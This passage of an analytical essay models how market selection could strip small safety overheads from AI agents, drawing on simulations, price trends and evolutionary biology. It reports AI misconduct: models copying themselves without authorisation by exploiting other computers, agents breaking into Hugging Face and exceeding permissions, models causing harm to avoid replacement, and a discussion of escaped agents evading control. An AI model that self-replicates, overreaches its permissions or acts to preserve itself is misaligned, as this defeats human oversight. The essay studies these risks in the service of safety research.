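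| Minute | 15 hours | 6 days | 0.0017% |

Hourly rounds would remove a 1% cost in less than six weeks, compared with about 120 years at the pace of the leading models. If agents do go through hourly rounds, the argument from speed is much stronger for them than for the models they run on.

These times assume that each round replaces the whole population. If a market replaces only a tenth of its agents every hour, a full turnover takes ten hours, and a cost of 1% per turnover takes about a year to remove.

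Short rounds also leave little time to measure a small difference. Suppose a vendor lets two agents answer 100 requests each in an hour and then copies whichever used less computing. If the hourly averages vary at random by 5%, the lean agent wins about 56% of these comparisons. If the vendor compares them after six minutes instead, each agent has answered only ten requests, the averages vary by about 16%, and the lean agent wins about 52% of the time. The vendor gets ten times as many rounds, but each has about a third of the effect, so removal is about three times as fast.

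The number of rounds needed also depends on the rule for copying. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who choose and prompt AI assistants by imitating one another. Each agent looked at a random peer and copied its traits with a probability that rose with the peer's payoff relative to its own, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent has a 50.25% chance of copying a peer that earned 0.01 more and a 49.75% chance of copying one that earned 0.01 less. A payoff difference of 0.01 is therefore a disadvantage of only about 0.5% per round, which would take about 1,840 rounds to remove instead of 914. Agents in the simulation also mutated, and the population kept fluctuating around an equilibrium without any type taking over completely.

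### Twenty agents in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI agents go bankrupt and copies of successful ones replace them. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

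Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer it submitted, right or wrong. An agent left the population if its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that survivor's prompt for the new agent. They told Sonnet to vary the prompt but not which changes would be useful.

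In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer and nothing for tokens. In the other, they paid one unit for each output token and nothing for mistakes. A neutral control had no payments. Two random agents left in each round, and rewritten prompts from random parents replaced theirs, so the control showed what rewriting does without selection. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, which means that they could not have adjusted their behaviour to the market on purpose. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

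| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per task, first and last round | Agents replaced per round | Founding lineages left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.99 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 2 | 6.7 |

Charging for tokens roughly halved their use. It also greatly reduced accuracy, although nothing in that market rewarded or punished it. The model needs tokens to work through the arithmetic, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Late prompts in this market included instructions to show no reasoning and, in one case, the line "Silence is mandatory". In the market with fines, some late prompts included instructions to double-check calculations,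 much like the refund agents' checks.

The control makes the result for the token market more convincing. Rewriting alone seemed to make agents wordier and more accurate, although this could be due to chance. Selection in the token market would have had to overcome any such tendency, yet both token use and accuracy ended far below the control. In the market with fines, accuracy ended significantly above the control but token use did not, so rewriting alone might explain the longer answers there.

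Selection achieved this in 25 rounds because it was very strong. Each run replaced about two agents per round, or 50 in total, which is 2.5 turnovers of the population. In the token market, an agent that always used 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that used fewer than 100 tokens never went bankrupt. On average, the largest founding lineage grew from one agent in 20 to 93% of the population, so its odds rose about 250-fold, or about ninefold per turnover. Some of this was luck, since some lineage always ends up largest, and in the control the largest reached 32%. Even so, the differences in success were far larger than a 1% cost.

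A 1% overhead would hardly have mattered in this market. An agent that used 312 tokens instead of 309 would have lost 212 units per round and still gone bankrupt in its fifth round. Over 2.5 turnovers, a 1% disadvantage per turnover would lower the share of agents with the overhead from 50% to about 49.4%. That change is smaller than one agent, which is 5% of a population of 20.

The experiment shows that a market can quickly remove a large overhead, even one that helps produce correct answers, if buyers don't check the work. The researchers deliberately kept the market rules simple and tested only one model and one kind of task. They had also used a pilot to adjust the population size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting. They note that agents that do poor work seem less likely to succeed where somebody verifies the results.

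### How to test a cost of 1%

More rounds alone would not let this experiment detect a 1% cost. If 10 of 20 agents carry the cost, those without it have a 55% chance of taking over, however long the run lasts. It would take roughly 800 runs to distinguish that reliably from the 50% expected without a cost.

A better test would start with 1,000 agents that have the same prompt and mark half of them as carriers, which would pay a 1% surcharge on their token bills. In each round, any agent could be replaced, and more profitable agents would get more copies. A surcharge would isolate the effect of the cost better than a longer prompt, because even one extra sentence could change an agent's behaviour in other ways.

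The first runs would copy prompts word for word, to measure the cost per round that a 1% surcharge produces. If that cost is also 1%, the carriers' share should fall from 50% to about 27% in 100 rounds. Luck would typically move the share in a single run by about 15 percentage points after 100 rounds, so ten runs with the surcharge and ten without should be enough to reveal the difference. The twenty runs would take two million turns by individual agents, compared with 15,000 in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues.

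Later runs would let a model rewrite the prompts while the mark stayed with each lineage. Big differences between prompts would then arise, as they would in a real market, and the surcharge might spread or disappear with the prompts that happen to carry it. These runs would test whether selection can still remove a 1% surcharge while much larger advantages are spreading. They would need many more repetitions, because a single excellent prompt could determine the result of a run.

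If the trait were an instruction in the prompt instead of a separate mark, copying would also have to be very faithful. When carriers are rare, selection removes a fraction s of them each round, while imperfect copying turns a fraction u of lean variants back into carriers. The two effects balance when the carriers' share is about u/s. If s is 1%, that share can fall to 1% only if copying restores the instruction in at most one of every 10,000 lean copies. A language model that rewrites prompts freely may well add an instruction to check the work to more than one in 10,000.

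### Are AI systems domesticated or feral?

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal PNAS in April 2026 that "evolvable AI" may soon emerge. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines it as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They fear a shift from the "breeder" scenario, in which humans control reproduction, to the open "ecosystem" scenario.

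They draw partly on digital experiments such as Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes parasites that evolved there, which skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Uncontrolled selection therefore removed an overhead in Tierra, but the saving was presumably large, and the parasites could skip those steps only because their neighbours still had them.

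Whether AI already evolves depends partly on the definition of evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) holds, as Hendrycks does, that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that this satisfies a minimal definition of natural selection. But in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that evolution is less fully Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. The article draws on *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich.

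Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* compares today's AI systems to domesticated animals. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where coding agents modify their own code and the successful ones produce offspring, humans set the tests that define success. PNAS published a shorter version of his argument as a commentary in July 2026.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that nobody has central control over open models, which anyone can copy and modify. Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still not blind. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different preferences produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and similarly varied preferences should make it less likely that all AI systems evolve towards one type.

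This reply is weaker for a small overhead than for a trait like aggression. Dog breeders wanted different things, but almost every vendor wants a lower computing bill. If thousands of vendors each drop whichever agent costs more, they select against the checks without knowing that the checks exist. Any vendors who value the checks will keep agents that have them, so Boudry's argument works best for traits that buyers can recognise.

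In their reply to the commentary, Müller and colleagues write that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts some risk but notes that farmers bred animals for millennia without understanding genetics. Judging by results is enough to remove the refund agents' checks, because a vendor needs to see only the bill.

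Müller and colleagues also report that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents into the wild.

### How many uncontrolled rounds have there been?

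According to Boudry, there have been no uncontrolled rounds so far, because humans have controlled AI systems throughout their history. Müller and colleagues do not give a number, but they also place current systems at the first steps at most. The two accounts differ mainly over how soon uncontrolled rounds could begin.

Boudry doubts that a drive for self-preservation would arise without a great deal of blind selection. He mentions thousands of generations in one essay and millions of rounds in the other. At one round an hour, 5,000 rounds would take about seven months and a million would take 114 years. At one round a minute, a million would take less than two years. His case therefore depends much more on whether humans control the copying than on how many rounds are needed.

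Losing a trait that some agents already lack could take far fewer rounds than evolving a new drive. If a mixed group of refund agents escaped and the whole population was replaced every hour, selection would take 38 days to remove a trait that put its carriers at a constant 1% disadvantage. But if the escaped agents all came from one agent and copied themselves exactly, selection would have no variation to act on.

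A 1% overhead would probably not be the main influence on which escaped agents survived. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help systems escape that control. Chance could also matter a lot. If defenders happened to delete half the carriers and none of the lean variants because of which servers each was running on, that one sweep would reduce the ratio of carriers to lean variants as much as 69 rounds with a 1% overhead.

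### Do goals vary among copies?

Boudry argues that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on whether it is propagated. He cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows that this need not hold for agents, because a prompt's results determined whether its lineage continued. But the researchers designed the market and controlled every replacement, so the experiment does not show that agents in use today face the same pressure.

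Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models get their goals from users' prompts and have no drives of their own. If so, goals vary widely among copies, but most of that variation is not heritable. An agent that books a flight for one customer does not pass that goal on to a copy that receives a different request. Selection can act on a goal only if something keeps it in the lineage, such as a system prompt that vendors copy from successful agents.

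Goals in prompts can therefore go through many rounds, but they are also the easiest for people to rewrite. Goals that training has built into the weights are harder to change, but all copies of a model share them, so their rounds mostly happen between one model and the next, which is much slower.

Open models are an exception because anyone can fine-tune them and share the result, so their copies can differ in their weights and therefore in goals that come from training. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose treating such variants as genetic material. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and merged models. Researchers could begin to use such records to count how many rounds agents go through and check whether any of their goals change.

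## Which changes in tasks, architectures and prices reset a cost?

Selection could remove the refund agents' checks in 38 days with a round every hour, but would need about 120 years with a round every seven weeks. Both figures assume that the checks keep costing 1%, but the agents will get new tasks, underlying models and prices during that time. Some of these changes undo earlier selection, while others speed it up or make no difference to it. The effect of each change depends on what it does to the odds of carriers.

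### Four kinds of change

Suppose that half the refund agents start as carriers and the checks cost 1% for 100 rounds, which lowers the carriers' share to 27%. Conditions then change, and the table shows the carriers' share after another 100 rounds.

| What happens after round 100 | Cost per round from then on | Carriers after round 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 11.8% |
| Every agent becomes ten times cheaper to run | 1% | 11.8% |
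| The checks become more expensive | 5% | 0.2% |
| The checks become cheaper | 0.1% | 24.9% |
| The checks begin to pay | −1% (a benefit) | 49.7% |
| A new model with the checks takes 80% of the market | 1% | 68.1% |
| A new model without the checks takes 80% of the market | 1% | 2.0% |

A tenfold fall in every rival's running costs does not change the speed of selection, because progress that all rivals share equally does not change their odds against each other.

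A change in the size of a cost affects how fast selection removes it. A hundred rounds of selection against a 5% cost have the same effect as 510 rounds against a 1% cost. If the cost falls from 1% to 0.1%, selection slows to a tenth of its former speed, but the progress already made remains.

If a cost becomes a benefit, selection increases the carriers' share instead of reducing it. A 1% benefit returns the carriers almost to their starting share in as many rounds as the 1% cost took to reduce it. If the cost keeps changing sign, the outcome depends on the average cost and the length of the epochs, as in the earlier calculations.

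A new founding model can move the odds much further in a single step. If it has the checks and takes 80% of the market, the carriers' share jumps from 27% to 85%, which undoes the equivalent of about 275 rounds of selection. If it lacks them, the share drops to 5%, as it would after another 186 rounds. The size of the jump depends on the new model's popularity, not on the cost of the checks. Only two of the changes in the table are resets, the one that makes the checks advantageous and the one that introduces a popular model that already has them.

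### How quickly a measure of success expires

Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath test, in July 2025. Most of the problem writers were mathematics professors and postdocs, who each condensed weeks of research into a problem that a computer could mark. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. According to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026. Astra also solved the only problem still unsolved by AI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026, so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision can account for only a small part of the rise.

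Those 14 months contain about nine rounds, one every seven weeks. Over nine rounds, a 1% cost lowers the share of carriers from 50% to 47.7%, and selection can reduce a trait's frequency from 99% to 1% only if the trait costs at least 64% per round. A small overhead in a leading model would therefore outlast the test almost unchanged. Agents with hourly rounds would go through more than 10,000 rounds in the same time, more than enough to remove a 1% cost.

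Once all the leading models pass a test, buyers have to choose between them on some other basis, but this does not in itself reset a cost. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, and that the leading companies' models have converged in ability, which shifts competition towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. This shift could strengthen the pressure against a trait that only adds to running costs. If the share of shops that choose their refund agent on running costs rises from a tenth to half, the pressure against the checks becomes roughly five times as strong.

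### When a new task makes a costly trait pay

When a test is saturated, the test that replaces it may reward different habits. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) presents 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Astra, which had almost reached the maximum score on an earlier test, solved two of them.

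The change also affects which habits are worth the tokens they use. Tier 4 marked only final answers. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, told Epoch that earlier AIs had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Justifying every step wastes tokens when only the answer counts, but it is necessary when Lean checks the whole proof. Opening every answer with a compliment would waste tokens on both tests. Burnham's test also sets a fixed budget, so compliments would leave less of it for the proof.

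The refund agents' checks can be a net cost on short tasks and a net benefit on long ones. Suppose an error in any step spoils the whole task, and the checks raise the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99.95% but add 1% to the bill. On one-step tasks, an agent with the checks completes about 0.9% fewer tasks for the same money than an agent without them. At 20 steps the two complete about the same number, and at 100 steps the agent with the checks completes about 4% more. Vendors who moved their agents from simple refunds to long insurance claims would therefore turn the cost into a benefit without changing the agents.

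Developers can also reverse a cost by adding a new test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation the company built after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its permissions. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that stays within its permissions will presumably abandon some tasks that another model would finish by exceeding them, so it does worse where developers count only finished tasks but better on the new evaluation.

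Even two versions of the same test can reward different behaviour. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with its standard set-up, in which a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The questions may also have differed, so the gap doesn't measure the value of notes. But a habit of writing careful notes uses tokens in every set-up and can help only where the notes are carried forward.

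Some new tasks leave a trait unused. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces misbehaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations. This training had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it did not reliably carry over to models that acted through tools. Similarly, if the refund agents moved to a job that involved no writing to customers, the checks might never run. Their cost would then be zero, and the share of carriers would not change until the agents wrote messages again.

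### When a new architecture starts a new lineage

A task may change so much that the old models cannot do it. One such change was the arrival of *vision-language models*, which handle images as well as text. Cebrian (2026) studied it in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, using the same Hugging Face records as Laufer and colleagues.

Few vision-language models came from fine-tuning, merging or compressing text models. About 60% of them are recorded as having no parent model. Of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-generating models, only 50 (0.218%) became vision-language models, and the rates for merged and compressed models were lower still. Among fine-tunes that were vision-language models, 94.5% had a parent that was also one.

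Suppose customers begin to send photographs of damaged goods, and shops need refund agents that can look at them. If the pattern in Cebrian's data held, most of the new agents would descend from founders outside the recorded lineages of the old ones. Even if 100 rounds of selection had reduced the share of text agents with the checks to 27%, the share among the new agents would depend on which founders happened to have them.

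There may be very few such founders. A single parent model accounts for 28% of the fine-tunes that one vision-language model passed on to another, and the top three account for 49%. If each of three leading founders had an independent 27% chance of running the checks, there would be a 39% chance that none did and a 2% chance that all did. Luck in one step could therefore matter more than long selection against a small cost.

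The figures probably overstate how often developers start from scratch, because developers report parent models themselves and a descendant with no parent listed looks like a root. Cebrian also notes that many vision-language models reuse a text model as their core. A trait in that core could carry over even when the records show no parent, so the 0.218% rate at which fine-tunes changed type doesn't measure the chance that a trait survives the change. That rate briefly reached 0.94% in November 2024, and Cebrian expects more conversions if developers adopt standard ways of attaching vision to existing models.

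Model families differed widely in how long they took to add a vision-language version. Google's Gemma had one about a month after its first text model, while the GLM family took about 26 months. At one round every seven weeks, even 26 months allows only about 16 rounds.

### What survives through data and written specifications

A trait can persist after a model's weights are replaced if later models learn from the same data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward favoured answers with creature words. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then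 spread to answers without that personality, and some of the models' own answers became training data for their successors.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that had favoured mentions of goblins and filtered the data, so training now discouraged the habit. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had that personality. Such a reversal can take a whole model generation to appear, because a model already in training still learns from data that the old reward shaped.

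Hidden traits pass through data much less reliably between models with different architectures. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained a "teacher" model to prefer a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on the numbers. When both came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the control group, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, only 14% of students passed that threshold, and the median gain was 2.5 points.

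*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. A Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, another copy of the model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same sequences named cats in only a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

The training method also affects whether traits pass between models. When Tang and colleagues let students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of this evidence concerns animal preferences in small models, so it doesn't show how often a habit like the checks would pass. But even rare transmission could preserve a trait with a small cost. If data restored the checks in one of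 every 1,000 lean lineages per round, a cost of 1% could not push the share of lineages with the checks below about 10%.

Written specifications are more dependable, because developers can apply the same document to any new model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a specification and explain its reasons, and then on examples of the behaviour it calls for. They tested the models in scenarios where an AI agent learns that a company may replace it and can cause harm to prevent this. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Both models belong to one family, so the experiment does not cover a radically new architecture, but each acquired the trait without using the other's weights.

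The documents a model reads before it is trained on examples can affect what it learns from them. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama model on identical statements of preference about cheese. One copy had first read documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other had read documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first later favoured cheaper goods in areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions. Old transcripts of refund agents checking their messages might likewise teach a new model to care about the truth or only to avoid fines, depending on what it had read first. A model that checked its messages only to avoid fines would stop checking when the fines stopped.

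Anthropic maintains such a document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour it intends. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, and that the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. If a specification for refund agents required the checks, each new founding model could start with them, even if selection had removed them from its predecessors. The checks would then last as long as developers kept the requirement in the specification.

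### How many days of progress a small overhead is worth

Prices change faster than architectures. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. Across the benchmarks, the price of a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year.

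This rate makes it possible to express an overhead in days. If the decline is steady, an agent built d days later costs 13^(−d/365) times as much to run. If the checks make up a share s of the carrier's bill, the lean variant costs 1 − s times as much as the carrier. The delay and the overhead are equivalent when

d = 365 × −ln(1 − s) / ln 13

This conversion gives about 1.4 days for an overhead of 1% and about 15 days for 10%, or closer to 14 if the 10% is added to the lean variant's bill. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to a computing bill, which converts to about 26 days.

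Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, possibly because the first company to get there can charge a premium for a while.

| Fall in price per year | 1% overhead | 10% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (when a score is new) | 0.8 days | 9 days |
| 13-fold (overall) | 1.4 days | 15 days |
| 4.7-fold (two years later) | 2.4 days | 25 days |

Handling refunds is hardly a new ability, so the last row may fit it best. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the price decline, from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year for token prices at some levels of performance. At those rates, falling prices offset a 1% overhead in between half a day and about three days. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in actual use. If prices fall more slowly there, offsetting the overhead takes longer.

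Timing can therefore easily outweigh a small cost in any one comparison. If the agent with the checks runs on technology two weeks newer than its rival's, its bill is about 8% lower despite the overhead. A shop that picks the cheaper agent then picks the one with the checks, so selection in that round favors the agent with the overhead.

But timing doesn't cancel the cost, because lean variants are just as likely as agents with the checks to have the newer technology. Suppose that in each round the agents meet in random pairs, and vendors replace the more expensive agent in each pair with a copy of the cheaper one. If all agents use equally recent technology, the lean variant wins every mixed pair, and the share of agents with the checks falls from 99% to 1% in nine rounds. If the gap in age between two agents varies at random with a standard deviation of 30 days, the lean variant wins only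 51.9% of mixed pairs. Selection still removes the checks, but the same fall takes about 240 rounds.

Two conditions limit even this effect. If both agents rent the same model from the same supplier, a price cut reaches them on the same day and gives neither an advantage over the other. If the checks cause delays, those delays add to the cost, so a vendor who needed three extra days to test the checks at every upgrade would be at a further disadvantage of about 2%.

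### When a change in prices resets the cost

The costs of a system's parts rarely change by the same proportion. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra needed a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, while OpenAI raised the price per token 2.5-fold. The higher price applies to every token, so it would leave the relative overhead of the refund agents' checks at 1%. But if a new model used a third as many tokens for the main work and as many as before for the checks, the overhead would grow to 3%, and selection would remove the checks about three times as fast.

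A cost can also fall when developers move a trait from the prompt into the weights. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic's document is over 35,000 tokens long. At Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, an agent that had to read a text of that length would pay 35 cents per request, or 3.5 cents with the 90% discount for stored text. Training the model on the text removes this charge, although the habits it learns may still use tokens.

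Hardware also shifts relative prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If prices fell in proportion to the growth in capacity, which is a strong assumption, an overhead that depended on raw computing would rise from 1% to about 1.8% of the cost of running an agent.

None of these shifts turns the cost into a saving. A general fall in the price of computing can, if the checks have some benefit whose value does not fall with it. Suppose that handling a refund uses 10 cents' worth of computing and the checks add a tenth of a cent. They also prevent one complaint in every 10,000 refunds, and each complaint costs the shop $5, so they save a twentieth of a cent per refund. At first the checks cost more than they save. They break even when the price of computing has halved, and after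 that they save more than they cost. The price halves in about 99 days if it falls 13-fold per year, and in about 163 days at the slower 4.7-fold rate.

If shops notice the saving and choose agents for it, falling prices will reset the cost of the checks within four rounds of model releases, at one round every seven weeks. A habit that saves nothing, like the goblins, gets cheaper at the same rate but never produces a net saving.

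## What if a model is chosen whole, or edited on purpose?

In most of the calculations so far, the checks are the only lasting difference between two refund agents. But a shop that switches agents gets everything about the new one, and can't choose its goals separately from its price or skill. Traits that pass to copies together are *linked*, and linkage can make a slightly costly trait spread. A developer, or an AI that designs other systems, can also change one trait deliberately, without waiting for agents to compete. This is a *directed edit*, and it can remove a small cost in a single release or keep a costly trait in use for as long as the developer likes.

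### A small cost that comes with a large improvement

Suppose a vendor finds a better way to look up orders, and agents that use it spread 20% faster. An advantage of that size is not unusual, since at the recent rate of price decline, technology that is a month newer is worth about as much. If the improvement first appears in an agent with the checks, that agent leaves 1.2 × 0.99 = 1.188 copies for every copy an ordinary lean variant leaves. It needs 53 rounds to go from 1% of the market to 99%, only three more than an improved agent without the checks.

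The table shows a market of 10,000 refund agents, half of them carriers, in which the improvement arises in a single agent whose line survives the first few rounds.

| Round | Carriers if nobody finds the improvement | Carriers if it arises in a carrier | Carriers if it arises in a lean variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| 60 | 35% | 87% | 4% |
| 80 | 31% | 99.5% | 0.1% |

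Within 80 rounds, the checks become either nearly universal or very rare, depending almost entirely on whether the improvement arose in an agent that has them. By the survival formula for new variants, the improved line has a 29.9% chance of lasting if it has the checks and a 31.4% chance if it doesn't. If the improvement is equally likely to arise in either kind of agent, agents with the checks therefore take over the market about 49% of the time. The checks have become a passenger trait, like the loss of ribose use in Lenski's bacteria, except that the checks put their carriers at a disadvantage.

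The checks still put an agent at a 1% disadvantage. Selection can act on that difference again once somebody builds an improved agent without the checks, but with only a 1% advantage, that agent needs about 1,800 rounds to take over. If another 20% improvement arises in an agent with the checks during that time, it can eliminate the new line without them.

Users of AI models already accept such packages. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects public comments on recent models. One user praised the coding of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash but preferred an older model for advice, because Flash seemed to moralise. Someone who chooses Flash for coding gets the moralising as well. A critic of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash complained of its convoluted prose but praised its work on several technical tasks. These are anecdotes, and Wu and colleagues found few comparable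 measurements for the newest models, so it is unclear how much such habits affect which models people use.

### How often improvements have to arrive

Whether small costs keep spreading in this way depends on how often large improvements occur. Good and Desai (2014) worked this out in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations* for organisms that do not exchange genes. They compare the roughly 1/s generations that selection needs to act on a cost of size s with T, the time it takes to settle which individual's descendants will eventually make up the whole population. Costs well below 1/T build up almost as if they were harmless, and costs well above 1/T rarely spread through the whole population.

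Without any improvements, T is about twice the population size, so a large population keeps out even very small costs. With regular improvements, T depends on how often they arrive. If they are rare enough to take over one at a time, T is the average wait between them. Good and Desai's formula then gives the rate at which new costly traits take over, relative to new traits with no effect at all:

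relative rate = (1 − s²/b²) / (1 + sT)

Here b is the benefit of each improvement. The table uses b = 20% and an improvement every 500 rounds.

| Cost of the trait | Rate relative to a trait with no cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 20% | 0% |

In a population of 10,000 without improvements, a trait with a 0.1% cost would take over about four times for every 100 million takeovers by costless traits. With an improvement every 500 rounds, it would take over twice for every three costless takeovers.

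If improvements arrive so often that several compete at once, T is about ln(b/u)/b, where u is the chance that a redesign produces an improvement. If one redesign in 10,000 brings a 20% improvement, T is about 38 rounds and the threshold 1/T is about 2.6%. The checks would then spread about two thirds as readily as a trait with no disadvantage.

This is a problem for the argument from speed. Faster iteration gives more rounds per year, but if a larger share of redesigns also bring big improvements, T falls and more small costs get through. Good and Desai conclude that populations that adapt faster will often accumulate a greater number of harmful mutations, and more damaging ones, although these make up a shrinking share of all the mutations that take over. Their formulas apply when harmful mutations slow adaptation only slightly.

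The harms that spread this way are mostly small. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, simulated 10,000 individuals in which new harmful mutations reduced fitness by 10% on average. When beneficial mutations were common, many harmful ones spread through the whole population with them, but these usually reduced fitness by less than 1% each. Harmful mutations slowed adaptation most when their average harm was about equal to the average benefit of a beneficial mutation. Selection quickly removed mutations that were more harmful than this, and milder ones did little damage.

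### Costly passengers in yeast

*Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* (Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski, 2011) tested linkage directly by following a gene variant that raises the mutation rate and immediately and substantially reduces fitness. In asexual yeast with two copies of each chromosome, the variant became more common in every population, and in some it had nearly taken over after 150 generations. In similar yeast that reproduced sexually, it declined towards extinction. Sex separates the variant from the beneficial mutations that arise alongside it, so its spread depends on its own effect on fitness.

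The variant also declined in asexual yeast with only one copy of each chromosome, so linkage did not guarantee its success. Unlike most variants that spread with other mutations, it helped to produce those mutations. A refund agent's checks would resemble it in this way only if they made further improvements more likely, for example by recording errors that developers could learn from.

Ordinary passengers seem to do much less harm. Buskirk and colleagues measured the fitness effects of 116 mutations that had spread with beneficial ones in asexual yeast. About 3% were significantly harmful, and only one lowered fitness by more than 1%. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* argues that many of the apparently neutral ones may have been slightly harmful. It estimates that 88% of all new mutations lower fitness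 by less than 1%, which is too little for most growth tests to detect one by one, although together they can lower fitness considerably. Anyone looking for small overheads in AI systems would face the same difficulty.

### Costs and benefits in tumours

In a tumour, selection acts on whole packages of mutations over a human lifetime. The cells do not exchange genes, so *driver* mutations, which make cells multiply faster, stay linked to all the other mutations in the same cell. In *Most cancers carry a substantial deleterious load due to Hill-Robertson interference*, Tilk, Tkachenko and colleagues (2022) examined 10,288 tumours of 33 types. They counted the mutations that change a protein and divided that count by the number expected without selection.

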